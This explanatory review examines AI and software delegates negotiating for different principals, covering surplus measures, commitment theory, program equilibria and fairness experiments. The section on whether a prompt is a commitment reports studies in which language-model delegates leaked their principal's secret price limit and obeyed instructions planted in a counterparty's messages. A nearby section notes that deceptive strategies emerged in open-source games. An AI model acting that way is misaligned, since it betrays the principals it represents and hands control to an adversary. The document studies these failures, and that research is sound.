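# AI delegates in negotiation: evidence on fairness and cooperation when machines bargain for different people

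## What an AI delegate is and how bargaining is measured

An AI delegate is an AI agent, or a simpler computer program, that bargains with other parties for a person or firm. That person or firm, called the principal, pays the agreed price and is bound by the contract. Economists have begun to treat such software as a new kind of market participant. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), for example, write about autonomous systems that search, negotiate and transact online for human principals. Researchers study whether people are as fair when they instruct a delegate as when they bargain in person, how closely delegates follow their principals' wishes, and who gains when one side has the better delegate.

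The experiments use two kinds of delegate. In the older work, from about 2016 on, participants mostly set up small programs that follow fixed rules, such as "accept any offer of $5 or more". Since 2024 most delegates have run on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and take instructions in ordinary language. A rule-following program does exactly what its principal entered, while a language model has to interpret loose instructions, and how it fills the gaps depends on its training. Results for one kind of delegate may therefore not hold for the other.

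### Who the machine bargains for

A machine counts as a delegate only if someone else receives the result of its bargaining. In many experiments, a person plays against a computer that represents nobody, so driving a hard bargain leaves no other person with less money. With a delegate, the bargain affects another person, even if the two people never meet. To make this clear to participants in a 2017 experiment, described in *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch told them that the computer agents would not enter the prize lottery themselves and that every ticket an agent earned would go to the participant it represented. A shop's chatbot that haggles over a discount is also a delegate, because the shop bears the result.

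Teams of agents that work for one owner differ from delegates that bargain for different principals. A firm might run a dozen agents that divide up a programming job and argue over who does what, but nothing they agree on moves money from one principal to another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a set input and a set output, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Delegates of different principals face the second situation.

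A delegate also differs from an adviser, which leaves the decision to a person. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave people three kinds of help in a trading game, all from the same language model. An Advisor proposed a move and the person decided whether to make it. A Coach commented on a move that the person had drafted. A Delegate acted on its own. Commercial products often blur the distinction by letting customers choose how much control to keep. CarEdge, an American company whose software haggles with car dealers, lets buyers review every message or let the software negotiate on its own.

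### Where delegates already bargain

Corporate purchasing is the most developed use of AI delegates. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart has deployed language-model agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone also use AI to negotiate, and describes the resulting contracts as binding. Vertice (2026), which sells a delegate for software purchasing, claims in a press release more than 4,000 negotiations and average savings of 18%. Consumers also use delegates. Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) reports the CarEdge chief executive's claim of over 2,000 paying customers within two months of the July 2025 launch, and *FishBargain*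 (2025) describes a bargaining agent for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

Negotiation between delegates is a newer development. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, note that AI agents have begun to negotiate legal contracts with one another. CarEdge's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the idea, told Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, that the AI company Sierra and Meta have announced a protocol that would let businesses recognise a customer's authorised agent.

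### What a bargain is worth

Suppose someone selling a used bicycle would accept at least $40, and a buyer would pay at most $100. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. The surplus, or total gain from a deal, is the difference, $60. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The two gains always add up to $60, and a price of $70 splits the surplus evenly.

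| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $70 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Sale at $90 | $50 | $10 | $60 |
| Sale at $110 | $70 | −$10 | $60 |
| Impasse (no sale) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The sales at $70 and $90 are equally efficient, although only one of them is even. An impasse is perfectly even but wastes the whole $60. "Bargaining well" can therefore mean reaching efficient deals or reaching even ones, and a delegate can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

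Delegates sometimes accept deals like the sale at $110, even though a buyer with a $100 limit should walk away. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable group never did.

Delay can also reduce the surplus. If each extra round of bargaining shrinks the bicycle's surplus by a tenth, a deal in the third round creates $48.60 instead of $60. In the same experiment, the models captured 95.4% of the possible surplus if delay did not shrink it. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and when delay did shrink the surplus, they lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to it.

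So far price is the only issue, and changing it just moves money between the buyer and the seller. Negotiation researchers call this "distributive" bargaining. If the parties can also trade over other terms, the surplus can grow, and the bargaining is "integrative". Suppose delivering the bicycle would cost the seller $5 and is worth $20 to the buyer. With delivery, the seller's reservation price rises to $45 and the buyer's to $120, so there is now $75 to share. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore score value creation (the size of the joint gain) separately from value claiming (how much of it a delegate captures for its own side).

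How a researcher counts impasses can change which delegate looks better. A stubborn delegate that insisted on $90 for the bicycle and sold it half the time would gain its seller $25 on average, while a milder one that always settled at $70 would gain $30. If the researcher counted only completed sales, the stubborn delegate's average would rise to $50 and it would look like the better choice. A similar reversal appeared in the multi-issue negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, where delegates with warm instructions earned more points than cold ones across all negotiations but fewer across those that ended in a deal.

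### Fair outcomes and fair feelings

Outcome fairness is how evenly the surplus is divided, as measured from the deal itself. To calculate it, one needs both reservation prices, and real bargainers have every reason to hide theirs. Experimenters get round this by assigning the values. Zhu and colleagues gave each player coloured chips with private cash values, which let them compute the largest total gain available in each game and score every group as a fraction of it. (An even split is only a yardstick, of course. Someone might think it perfectly fair for the poorer party to get more.)

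Perceived fairness is how fair the principals say the deal was, which can easily differ from how fair the outcome was. A buyer who pays $90 for the bicycle knows that this is $10 under the limit but never learns that the seller would have accepted $40, and so may be satisfied. Similarly, in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market for employees' belongings, people rated deals made by a weaker model as fair as those made by a stronger one, even though the weaker model got worse prices.

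Vaccaro and colleagues measured "subjective value", the impression a delegate leaves on its counterpart, using ratings from the AI agents themselves. In a validation study, those ratings correlated with human ones at 0.58, a real but loose relationship, so they are no substitute for asking the principals.

### Three games and the strategy method

Much of the evidence comes from games that strip bargaining down to one or two choices.

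In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and the responder can only accept or refuse. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $8 and the responder gets $2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. De Melo and colleagues summarise a long record in which proposers usually offer 40 to 50% of the sum and responders often refuse offers of about 20%, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

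The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the option to refuse. One player divides the $10, and a split of $8 and $2 is final. Since the divider doesn't have to worry about a refusal, comparing the two games helps to separate generosity from caution.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. Suppose that both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet mutual defection leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. (The collective-risk dilemma extends this sort of conflict to a group that must jointly pay enough to reach a target or risk losing what its members have kept.)

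The bicycle sale becomes an ultimatum game if the seller says "$90, take it or leave it." The seller is then offering the buyer $10 of the $60 surplus, or about 17%. People often refuse shares of about that size in the laboratory, where they know the total being divided, but the buyer in our example doesn't know it.

Experimenters can run these games in real time or use the strategy method, in which people state beforehand what they would do in every possible situation. In a $10 ultimatum game with whole-dollar offers, a responder would give eleven answers, one for each offer from $0 to $10, and only the answer for the actual offer would count. Setting up a simple delegate is nearly the same. De Melo and colleagues had participants program their agents by marking each possible offer "accept" or "reject" before play began. This works only when there are few enough possible situations to list,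 which is not the case when people negotiate in free conversation.

### How a principal gives a delegate its task

There are four main ways to do it, and they ask very different amounts of the principal:

- Picking from a menu. The bicycle's seller might choose between a ready-made delegate that never goes below $80 and another that offers to split the difference. The choice is quick, but the seller can't express a wish that nobody put on the menu.
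- Setting rules or parameters. The seller enters a floor of $40, or a yes or no for each price. Vertice's customers can choose which outcomes to prioritise (price, payment terms, contract length) and set the tone.
- Writing a prompt, that is, instructions in ordinary language. The 278 participants in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran wrote prompts for delegates that then met in over 180,000 negotiations.
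- Answering an interview. The agent asks the principal what they want and works from the answers. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with an agent for about five minutes about their reading tastes before it went to trade books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books then agreed with their principals' own rankings on 61% of pairs, where guessing would manage 50%.

A delegate's instructions can combine goals, fixed limits and discretion. A sample prompt in *BazaarBench* (2026), a test market for language-model delegates, tells the delegate to pursue its principal's surplus and to keep the buyer's true maximum price secret. It also sets that maximum and the seller's minimum as hard constraints. Within those limits, the delegate decides when to counter and when to walk away.

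An instruction also need not match the principal's real situation. A seller who needs cash by Friday can tell a delegate to bargain as though there were no hurry. Liang and Xu treat the patience written into the delegate's prompt as separate from how much delay actually hurts the principal. In their experiment, both sides knew the prompted patience levels, which accounted for 90% of the variation in the surplus split that the design could explain. A principal may therefore do better with a delegate whose stated priorities differ from the principal's own.

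## Commitment: what theory predicts when both sides appoint a delegate

A principal can gain from a delegate that is less free to compromise than the principal would be in person. Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining*, using the example of a house that the buyer values at $20,000 but wants to buy for $16,000. Announcing a final offer of $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows that the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them, so they really would refuse it, and the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. The buyer has made a commitment, a choice fixed in advance that the chooser can't revise during the bargaining.

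Appointing an agent can serve as a commitment in place of the bet. Schelling imagines an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. An agent can also have incentives of its own. An insurance company's threat to go to court is more convincing than a private motorist's because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

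The tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment, believes the buyer cannot get out of it, and is still free to respond. If the other side doesn't see it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The second condition can fail if, for example, the seller of the house might offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would reopen the bargaining. Schelling describes the third condition with the legal phrase "last clear chance", meaning that the committed party leaves the other with the last opportunity to prevent a breakdown. If two people bargain by letter and each letter binds its writer on signature, the letters can cross in the post, leaving both writers stuck with incompatible demands and no sale.

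Real commitments are often weaker than this, and a party can back down if it accepts some loss. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models that case. In the model, the two sides either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and lose time before one side concedes at a loss.

### A game of appointing delegates

Take the bicycle again, with its $60 of surplus between $40 and $100. Each side appoints either a tough delegate, which insists on three quarters of the surplus, or a flexible one, which gives way to a tough delegate and splits the surplus evenly with another flexible one. A tough delegate for the seller holds out for $85, and a tough delegate for the buyer holds out for $55. (The example assumes that both reservation prices are known and that a flexible delegate can recognise a tough one.)

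| | Buyer appoints a flexible delegate | Buyer appoints a tough delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller appoints a flexible delegate** | Sale at $70: seller gains $30, buyer $30 | Sale at $55: seller gains $15, buyer $45 |
| **Seller appoints a tough delegate** | Sale at $85: seller gains $45, buyer $15 | Impasse: $0 each |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. A tough delegate earns $45 instead of $30 against a flexible one, and a flexible delegate earns $15 instead of nothing against a tough one. So if the seller appoints first and the buyer sees the appointment, the seller gains by committing, as in Schelling's argument. The seller picks a tough delegate, the buyer responds with a flexible one, and the bicycle sells for $85.

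The outcome is harder to predict if both sides choose at the same time. There are two Nash equilibria (pairs of choices that neither side would want to change on its own) in which exactly one delegate is tough, but nothing in the game determines which side appoints the tough one. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random between a tough and a flexible delegate. If the other side appoints a tough delegate with probability *q*, a tough delegate earns 45(1 − *q*) on average, and a flexible one earns 30(1 − *q*) + 15*q*, or 30 − 15*q*. The two are equal when *q* is one half, and each side then expects $22.50. Together they expect $45 of the $60, because a quarter of negotiations pair two tough delegates and end in impasse.

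The averages are the same without anyone tossing a coin if half of all buyers and half of all sellers use tough delegates and strangers meet at random.

A larger demand makes a tough delegate more attractive to each principal, but it also makes more negotiations fail and leaves both principals with less on average. If a tough delegate demands a share *s* of the surplus, the same calculation gives *q* = 2*s* − 1. With a demand of 60%, a fifth of delegates are tough and 4% of negotiations fail. With a demand of 90%, four fifths are tough, 64% of negotiations fail, and each side earns $10.80 on average.

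### Contracts that the other side can and cannot see

Economists call this use of agents "strategic delegation". In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) analysed games in which the principals hire agents under contracts that everyone knows. They proved that any efficient outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the game with agents, even if one rules out threats that nobody would carry out. That includes cooperative outcomes that the principals could not sustain by playing in person. They illustrate this with two competing firms.

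The bicycle example roughly shows how a contract can do this. Suppose each contract pays the delegate a fee only if its principal gains at least $30. Only a price of $70 earns both fees. The buyer would gain nothing by raising the target to $45, because the seller's delegate would still have no reason to accept less than $70. But targets of $45 for the seller and $15 for the buyer would be just as stable, so observable contracts make an even split possible but no more likely than a lopsided one.

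Most of this no longer holds if the contracts are secret. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a hidden contract cannot commit a principal in the standard case, in which principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent. The other side cannot react to an instruction it doesn't know about, so the principal's best secret instruction is the best reply to whatever the other side was going to do anyway, and the principal could have made that reply in person. Katz adds that the standard case is not the typical one. Terms that a principal writes to motivate an agent or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect.

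Hiring an agent can also affect the outcome when the other side cannot see the agent's contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a small ultimatum game with two possible offers. One leaves the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the other reverses the amounts. A responder who plays in person accepts the $1, so the proposer offers $1. If the responder instead hires an agent who is paid only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, and the proposer can read the contract, the offer rises to $5. If the proposer sees only that there is an agent, the offer may still rise, because the proposer can infer that nobody would pay an agent merely to accept $1. Koçkesen and Ok show that this inference works in a broad class of games, as long as hiring is cheap enough to be worthwhile, only one side can hire, and nobody renegotiates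 the contract later.

Koçkesen and Ok's argument is much less convincing for AI delegates because it relies on hiring being a deliberate and costly act. A buyer who lets software haggle over a bicycle may only want to save time, so the seller learns little about the software's instructions from the buyer's decision to use it.

### Programs that read each other

When instructions are visible, one side's instruction can depend on the other's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) worked this out for computer programs, which can be both run and read as text. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

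With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program cooperate and earn $3 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most $1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium in a game played only once. Tennenholtz calls this a "program equilibrium" and proves that the method also works in games other than the prisoner's dilemma, where it can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

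Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give a similar example with human agents in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. Two divorcing spouses face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each lawyer knows the other's type, and both spouses do best to hire flexible lawyers. The flexible delegates in the bicycle game fared worse because they gave way to tough ones, which made toughness an advantage.

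Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. They avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's written commitment rather than on the final price.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out a more practical weakness of Tennenholtz's program. The equilibrium is very fragile, because if someone writes a slightly different version of the program, the texts no longer match and both players defect, even though they wanted the same thing. Later work tries to make programs respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. For example, Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates its opponent.

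Cooperation doesn't require perfect visibility either. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) find that the game reduces to the original one when programs have no information about each other, and that more information sustains more cooperation. Language models can write such programs themselves, but being able to read a program doesn't remove the need for caution. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that their opponents could inspect, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

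### Making a clash harmless

Programs that copy or simulate each other work well if the players agree on what cooperation would be, but in Chicken they may not agree. The bicycle's buyer and seller could settle on $70 in advance, but a seller who expects the buyer to give way would see that as a loss of $15. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that each side has a reason to say it expects the other to give way, whether or not it really expects this.

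In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to a game that leave nobody worse off, however the delegates would have played the original game. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. Each commission can send an army and either demand the desert or hold back. If both demand it, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. The countries could also send their leaders without armies, but the commissions would never choose that, because having an army is better whatever the other country does.

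The two parliaments now tell their commissions to send only leaders, and to count a clash between two leaders as −3, as they would have counted a war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one. The commissions face the same game as before with new labels, so they should make the same choices. But whenever they would have gone to war, two unarmed leaders now make rival demands. That outcome is actually worth 1 to each country.

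A bicycle sale could work in a similar way. Suppose the delegates decide whether to dig in or give way, with the payoffs in the table above. The principals agree that if both delegates dig in, the bicycle will still sell for $70, but the delegates continue to treat that outcome as worth nothing. All other outcomes stay the same. If each delegate digs in half the time, each principal's expected gain rises from $22.50 to $30. A seller who was sure of getting $85 also loses nothing, because the arrangement only changes what happens when both delegates dig in.

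This result depends on the delegates' false accounting. If they valued a clash at its real $30, digging in would be better whatever the other delegate did, so both would always dig in and the price would be $70. The seller who expected $85 would then have been right to object.

The proof also assumes that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. That is reasonable for an idealised player, but only experiments can show whether a language model would bargain just as cautiously after reading that deadlock leads to a sale at $70.

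Other versions require different powers of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players pay one another, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the game turns out. In randomly generated games, payments between the players made safe improvements much more common. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that renegotiate by moving to an outcome that is better for both if their usual demands clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check only afterwards, by looking at what happened. That may be the most realistic version for commercial delegates, since a firm can keep a record of a negotiation without publishing its instructions.

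### Obedient delegates can still do badly

Two tough delegates can deadlock over a bicycle even though each has done what its principal asked. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes such "cooperation" problems among delegates from "control" problems between a delegate and its principal, such as disobedience. Either kind can arise because the parties want different things (alignment) or because they want compatible things but cannot work out how to get them (capabilities).

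They illustrate the distinction with two self-driving cars. Each car can take the motorway, worth 6, or the beach road, worth 2. Congestion costs each car 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, one would have got 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. If these payoffs match the passengers' preferences, neither car has let its own passenger down, but the passengers still do worse on average than they could have.

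Sourbut and colleagues prove that this loss can be almost as large as the game allows, even if every delegate shares its principal's preferences exactly and never makes a mistake. Better cooperation helps, but it doesn't guarantee the largest total gain for the principals, because the delegates may weigh one principal's interests more heavily than another's. In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals' average welfare rose with each of four qualities: alignment and capability for control, and alignment and capability for cooperation. In their main example, which uses small games where coordination is easy, alignment mattered more than capability.

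They don't study how principals choose their delegates in response to one another, which is the subject of the bicycle game. Combining the two suggests that a seller may pick a delegate because it cooperates badly, and that if the buyer does the same, better control of each delegate makes an impasse more likely.

### Is a prompt a commitment?

All these results depend on whether the other side can see the delegate's instructions and whether those instructions can still change. The simple programs in the older experiments meet the second condition because they can't depart from their rules, but the opponent may not know what those rules are. The same logic applies to groups, where a delegate programmed in advance can commit its principal to a contribution. Delegates that run on language models meet both conditions less well.

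The other side usually can't inspect a delegate's prompt. It sees only the delegate's messages, and a bluffing delegate can write "my instructions forbid anything below $85" as easily as a truthful one. The bargainers in Liang and Xu's experiment knew how patient their counterparts had been prompted to be, but only because the experimenters told them.

Even a published prompt would leave doubt about how an agent will behave, because its behavior also depends on the model that runs the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that a firm could change the incentives in every negotiation its agent conducts by replacing the underlying model, without any signal to the other side. This is also a problem for Tennenholtz's approach, because comparing the text of two prompts shows very little about whether the agents will behave alike. Identical prompts may produce different behavior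 on different models, and differently worded prompts may produce the same behavior.

Principals often have good reason to keep the prompt hidden, too. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which a delegate sells a Honda Civic with an asking price of $15,000 and a secret minimum of $12,000, and the buyer begins by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. Letting the buyer read the prompt would reveal that minimum. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much a delegate can lose by disclosing its limit. A rule-following delegate that normally captured 70% of the attainable surplus captured none after stating its limit, because the scripted counterparty then offered exactly that amount and refused to move. A real counterparty might exploit the information less fully. Still, a seller who wants to use a visible prompt as a commitment has to set a limit above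 the true minimum, say $14,000, and then refuse a buyer who would have paid $13,000.

Liu's results also cast doubt on whether a prompt is fixed. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in simulated consumer negotiations. The models revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. When the counterparty's message contained a planted instruction, such as an order to accept the offer, they obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases. Schelling noted that a skilled negotiator can sometimes argue opponents out of their commitments, and a planted instruction can do that without any argument. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest commercial systems may well hold firmer. But because models vary so much, a counterparty who doesn't know which model it faces can't tell how firmly that model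 will keep to its prompt.

Ordinary software outside the model could enforce a price floor more reliably, since nothing in the conversation would alter it. But it would not show the other side that the floor was fixed, and the principal could still be reached. In Liu's simulations, the delegate could ask its principal for approval at any point, and in 30% of the situations the principal changed the limit partway through. Most customers would consider that good service, but in Schelling's terms it is a weakness, because his purchasing agent drew strength from directors who could not meet for months. If the seller can answer a message in ten seconds, the buyer has good reason to tell the delegate to ask again.

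A firm limit can also prevent a deal if it is set in the wrong place. One of Liu's rule-following delegates never conceded, and the counterparty walked away in 97% of negotiations. Liu had programmed the counterparty to leave after repeated proposals far beyond anything it could accept, so the figure doesn't measure how often a person would leave. But it illustrates a danger that is missing from the bicycle table, where everyone knows both reservation prices. A seller who guesses that the buyer would pay $130 and commits a delegate to $110 gets no sale if the buyer's real limit is below $110, however visible and believable the commitment is.

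The firms that supply delegates might provide some of the missing credibility. Schelling's insurance company was believable because it had many other claims to consider, and a firm whose delegate bargains for thousands of customers is in a similar position. Counterparties who meet the same delegate repeatedly can learn whether it sticks to its final offers, even if they never see its prompt. For that to work, the firm would have to keep the delegate's behavior stable when it changes the underlying model and limit how easily customers can overrule the delegate.

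## Choosing in advance: why people often give their delegates fair instructions

In several experiments, people told their delegates to be fairer than they were in person. Models of strategic delegation assume that principals choose whatever instructions earn them the most, but real people also have views about how to treat others. Most of this evidence comes from Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch. The delegates in their experiments were all simple programs with almost no freedom to make decisions, so the results show what instructions people give, not how well a delegate follows them.

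### Fairer offers through an agent

*Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) reported an experiment with 194 Americans recruited online. Each participant played two games, the ultimatum game and the impunity game, dividing 20 lottery tickets with a stranger in each. Each game had its own $30 lottery. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their own share, so a purely selfish proposer would offer nothing.

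Some participants made their offers directly, and others programmed an agent with the offer it should make. The researchers told participants whether the stranger was deciding in person or through an agent. In fact, every participant faced the same computer script.

People offered more through an agent (7.09 tickets on average) than directly (6.33), but they offered less to other people's agents (6.29) than to other people (7.13). Both differences are small. Using an agent explained about 2% of the variation in offers not explained by the other factors (partial η² = 0.022). Personality made a much larger difference, with participants whom a questionnaire classed as cooperators offering 8.01 tickets and the rest offering 5.41.

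As far as the data show, the gap between agent and direct offers was about as large in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game, so people probably didn't program higher offers only because they feared a refusal.

A proposer who uses an agent offers about 0.8 tickets more, and a proposer who faces an agent offers about 0.8 tickets less. If these effects add up, they roughly cancel when both sides delegate, and one delegate would offer another about as much as people offer each other in person. Someone who delegates while everyone else bargains in person would offer more and receive less. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think designers can reduce it by reminding people that there is a person behind the agent.

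*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), a later journal article, begins with an experiment of the same design. It had 197 participants and nearly the same averages, 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 directly. The experiment is probably a new analysis of the 2016 data, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

The article also describes the script that decided whether to accept offers. It always accepted 10 tickets or more, accepted 8 or 9 tickets 75% of the time and 4 to 7 tickets 25% of the time, and rejected anything lower. Against this script, an even split was the most profitable offer in the ultimatum game, because it left the proposer with 10 tickets for certain, while an offer of 8 left 12 tickets 75% of the time, or 9 on average. So a fair instruction in this game can also be prudent, although the participants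 couldn't have known how the script worked.

### Stricter refusals

If people program higher offers out of generosity, they might also let their agents accept bad offers. If they are applying a standard of fairness, their agents should refuse bad offers more often. De Melo and colleagues predicted more refusals and tested this in three later experiments.

In each one, a scripted proposer offered only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. Participants who played directly answered the offer when they saw it, while those with an agent had already filled in the agent's list of possible offers. The table shows how often people accepted the low offer, averaged over the ultimatum and impunity games.

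| Experiment | Participants | Directly | Through a computer agent | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 145 | 53% | 37% | 38% (through another person) |
| 2018, second experiment | 198 | 62% | 39% | None |
| 2018, third experiment | 300 | 60% | 45% | 46% (strategy method, no agent) |

Each time, people were stricter when they acted through an agent. The effects were somewhat larger than those on offers (partial η² of 0.052, 0.088 and 0.034), though the first and third values also reflect the comparison conditions. In the 2018 experiments, it made no difference whether the bad offer came from a person or from a person's agent.

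De Melo and colleagues call this fairer behavior because behavioral economists count people as fair if they make even offers and reject uneven ones. Rejecting an uneven offer doesn't make the result fairer for the people involved. In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with no tickets, and in the impunity game it turns a split of 17 tickets and 3 into 17 and 0.

Strict instructions could still earn people more if the other side knew about them and made a better offer, as in the theory of commitment. These experiments couldn't test this, because the scripted proposers made the same offer whatever the participants had decided.

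### The same effect without a machine

In one of the comparison conditions in the table, de Melo and colleagues (2017) asked participants to instruct another person instead of a computer agent, using the same list of possible offers. These participants became just as strict as those instructing a computer agent, accepting 38% of the bad offers compared with 37%.

In the third experiment of 2018, one group played for themselves using the strategy method, reporting their decisions in advance on a screen much like the one for programming an agent. They accepted 46% of the bad offers, compared with 45% for people with agents and 60% for people who answered on the spot. Using an agent therefore probably matters only because programming it makes people decide in advance.

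This is good evidence, but it does not rule out some effect of the machine itself. With about 100 people in each group, the data are still consistent with a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction between the agent and the strategy method, and the whole effect was only about 15 points.

The control also covers only responders. A responder who programs an agent has to consider 21 possible offers, but a proposer just enters one number, as they would in person. So the need to work through many cases can't easily explain why people made higher offers through an agent. Perhaps choosing the number a little earlier is enough to raise offers, or perhaps the agent does matter for proposers. An experiment in which proposers wrote down their offers in advance, without an agent, would help distinguish these explanations.

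Older research on the strategy method is mostly consistent with this. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Güth and Tietz, who found that proposers made more even offers when they considered all the options beforehand. A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the method led to higher offers and more refusals of unfair ones. Brandts and Charness, however, found no difference between the strategy method and direct play in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken.

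### A negotiation with an unfair buyer

The last experiment of 2018 used a task closer to real bargaining. Each of 96 participants sold a batch of mobile phones and negotiated over the price, warranty and length of the financing contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller, and points became tickets for a $30 lottery. A seller who reached no deal got no tickets.

The buyer was a script that barely conceded. Its first offer was worth 30 points to the seller, and its sixth and last was worth 140. Participants didn't know in advance how many rounds there would be.

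Sellers in the agent group trained their delegates by example. They saw three sample offers for each of seven rounds and said whether they would accept each one and, if not, what they would ask for instead. The researchers told them the agent would use machine learning to work out what to do in other situations. Some of the sample offers were identical to the ones the script made, so the researchers could compare the two groups' decisions directly.

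Of the sellers with agents, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. Sellers with agents lowered their demands by an average of 80 points over the negotiation, compared with 266 for the others. In the last round, sellers with agents were still asking for 484 points, while the others asked for 307. These effects were larger than the effect on offers, with correlation coefficients (*r*) ranging from 0.22 for reaching a deal to 0.40 for conceding.

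De Melo and colleagues interpret this as a stronger concern for fairness, because the sellers refused to give in to an unfair buyer. But a greedy seller would also have refused. Telling the two apart would require a buyer who offered a nearly even split. A fair-minded seller's agent should accept that offer, while a greedy seller's agent should ask for more.

The two groups also saw different offers. The samples for training an agent included offers worth up to 470 points, while sellers who negotiated directly never saw one above 140. A seller who has just seen a 470-point offer may well find 140 points insulting, whether or not a delegate is involved.

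### Programming a car to cooperate

The largest study looked at a conflict between private comfort and the common good instead of the division of money. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) ran five experiments with a total of 1,225 participants to test whether people would cooperate when they acted through a self-driving car.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with three other people. Participants had to decide whether to turn on the air conditioning in their stopped car, which would make them more comfortable but was worse for the environment. Everyone decided at the same time, without communicating, and the situation came up ten times. Half the participants chose each time, and the other half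 programmed their cars beforehand. Those who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off significantly more often, whether they were selfish or unselfish.

The other four experiments looked at why this happened and how far it extended. Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, summarises them:

- The second found that programming made the selfish short-term reward less relevant to people's decisions, which led them to cooperate more.
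- In the third, participants could reprogram their cars during the interaction, and the effect remained.
- The fourth showed that people adjusted their programs to how the other players behaved.
- The fifth replaced the cars with an abstract version of the dilemma and found the same effect.

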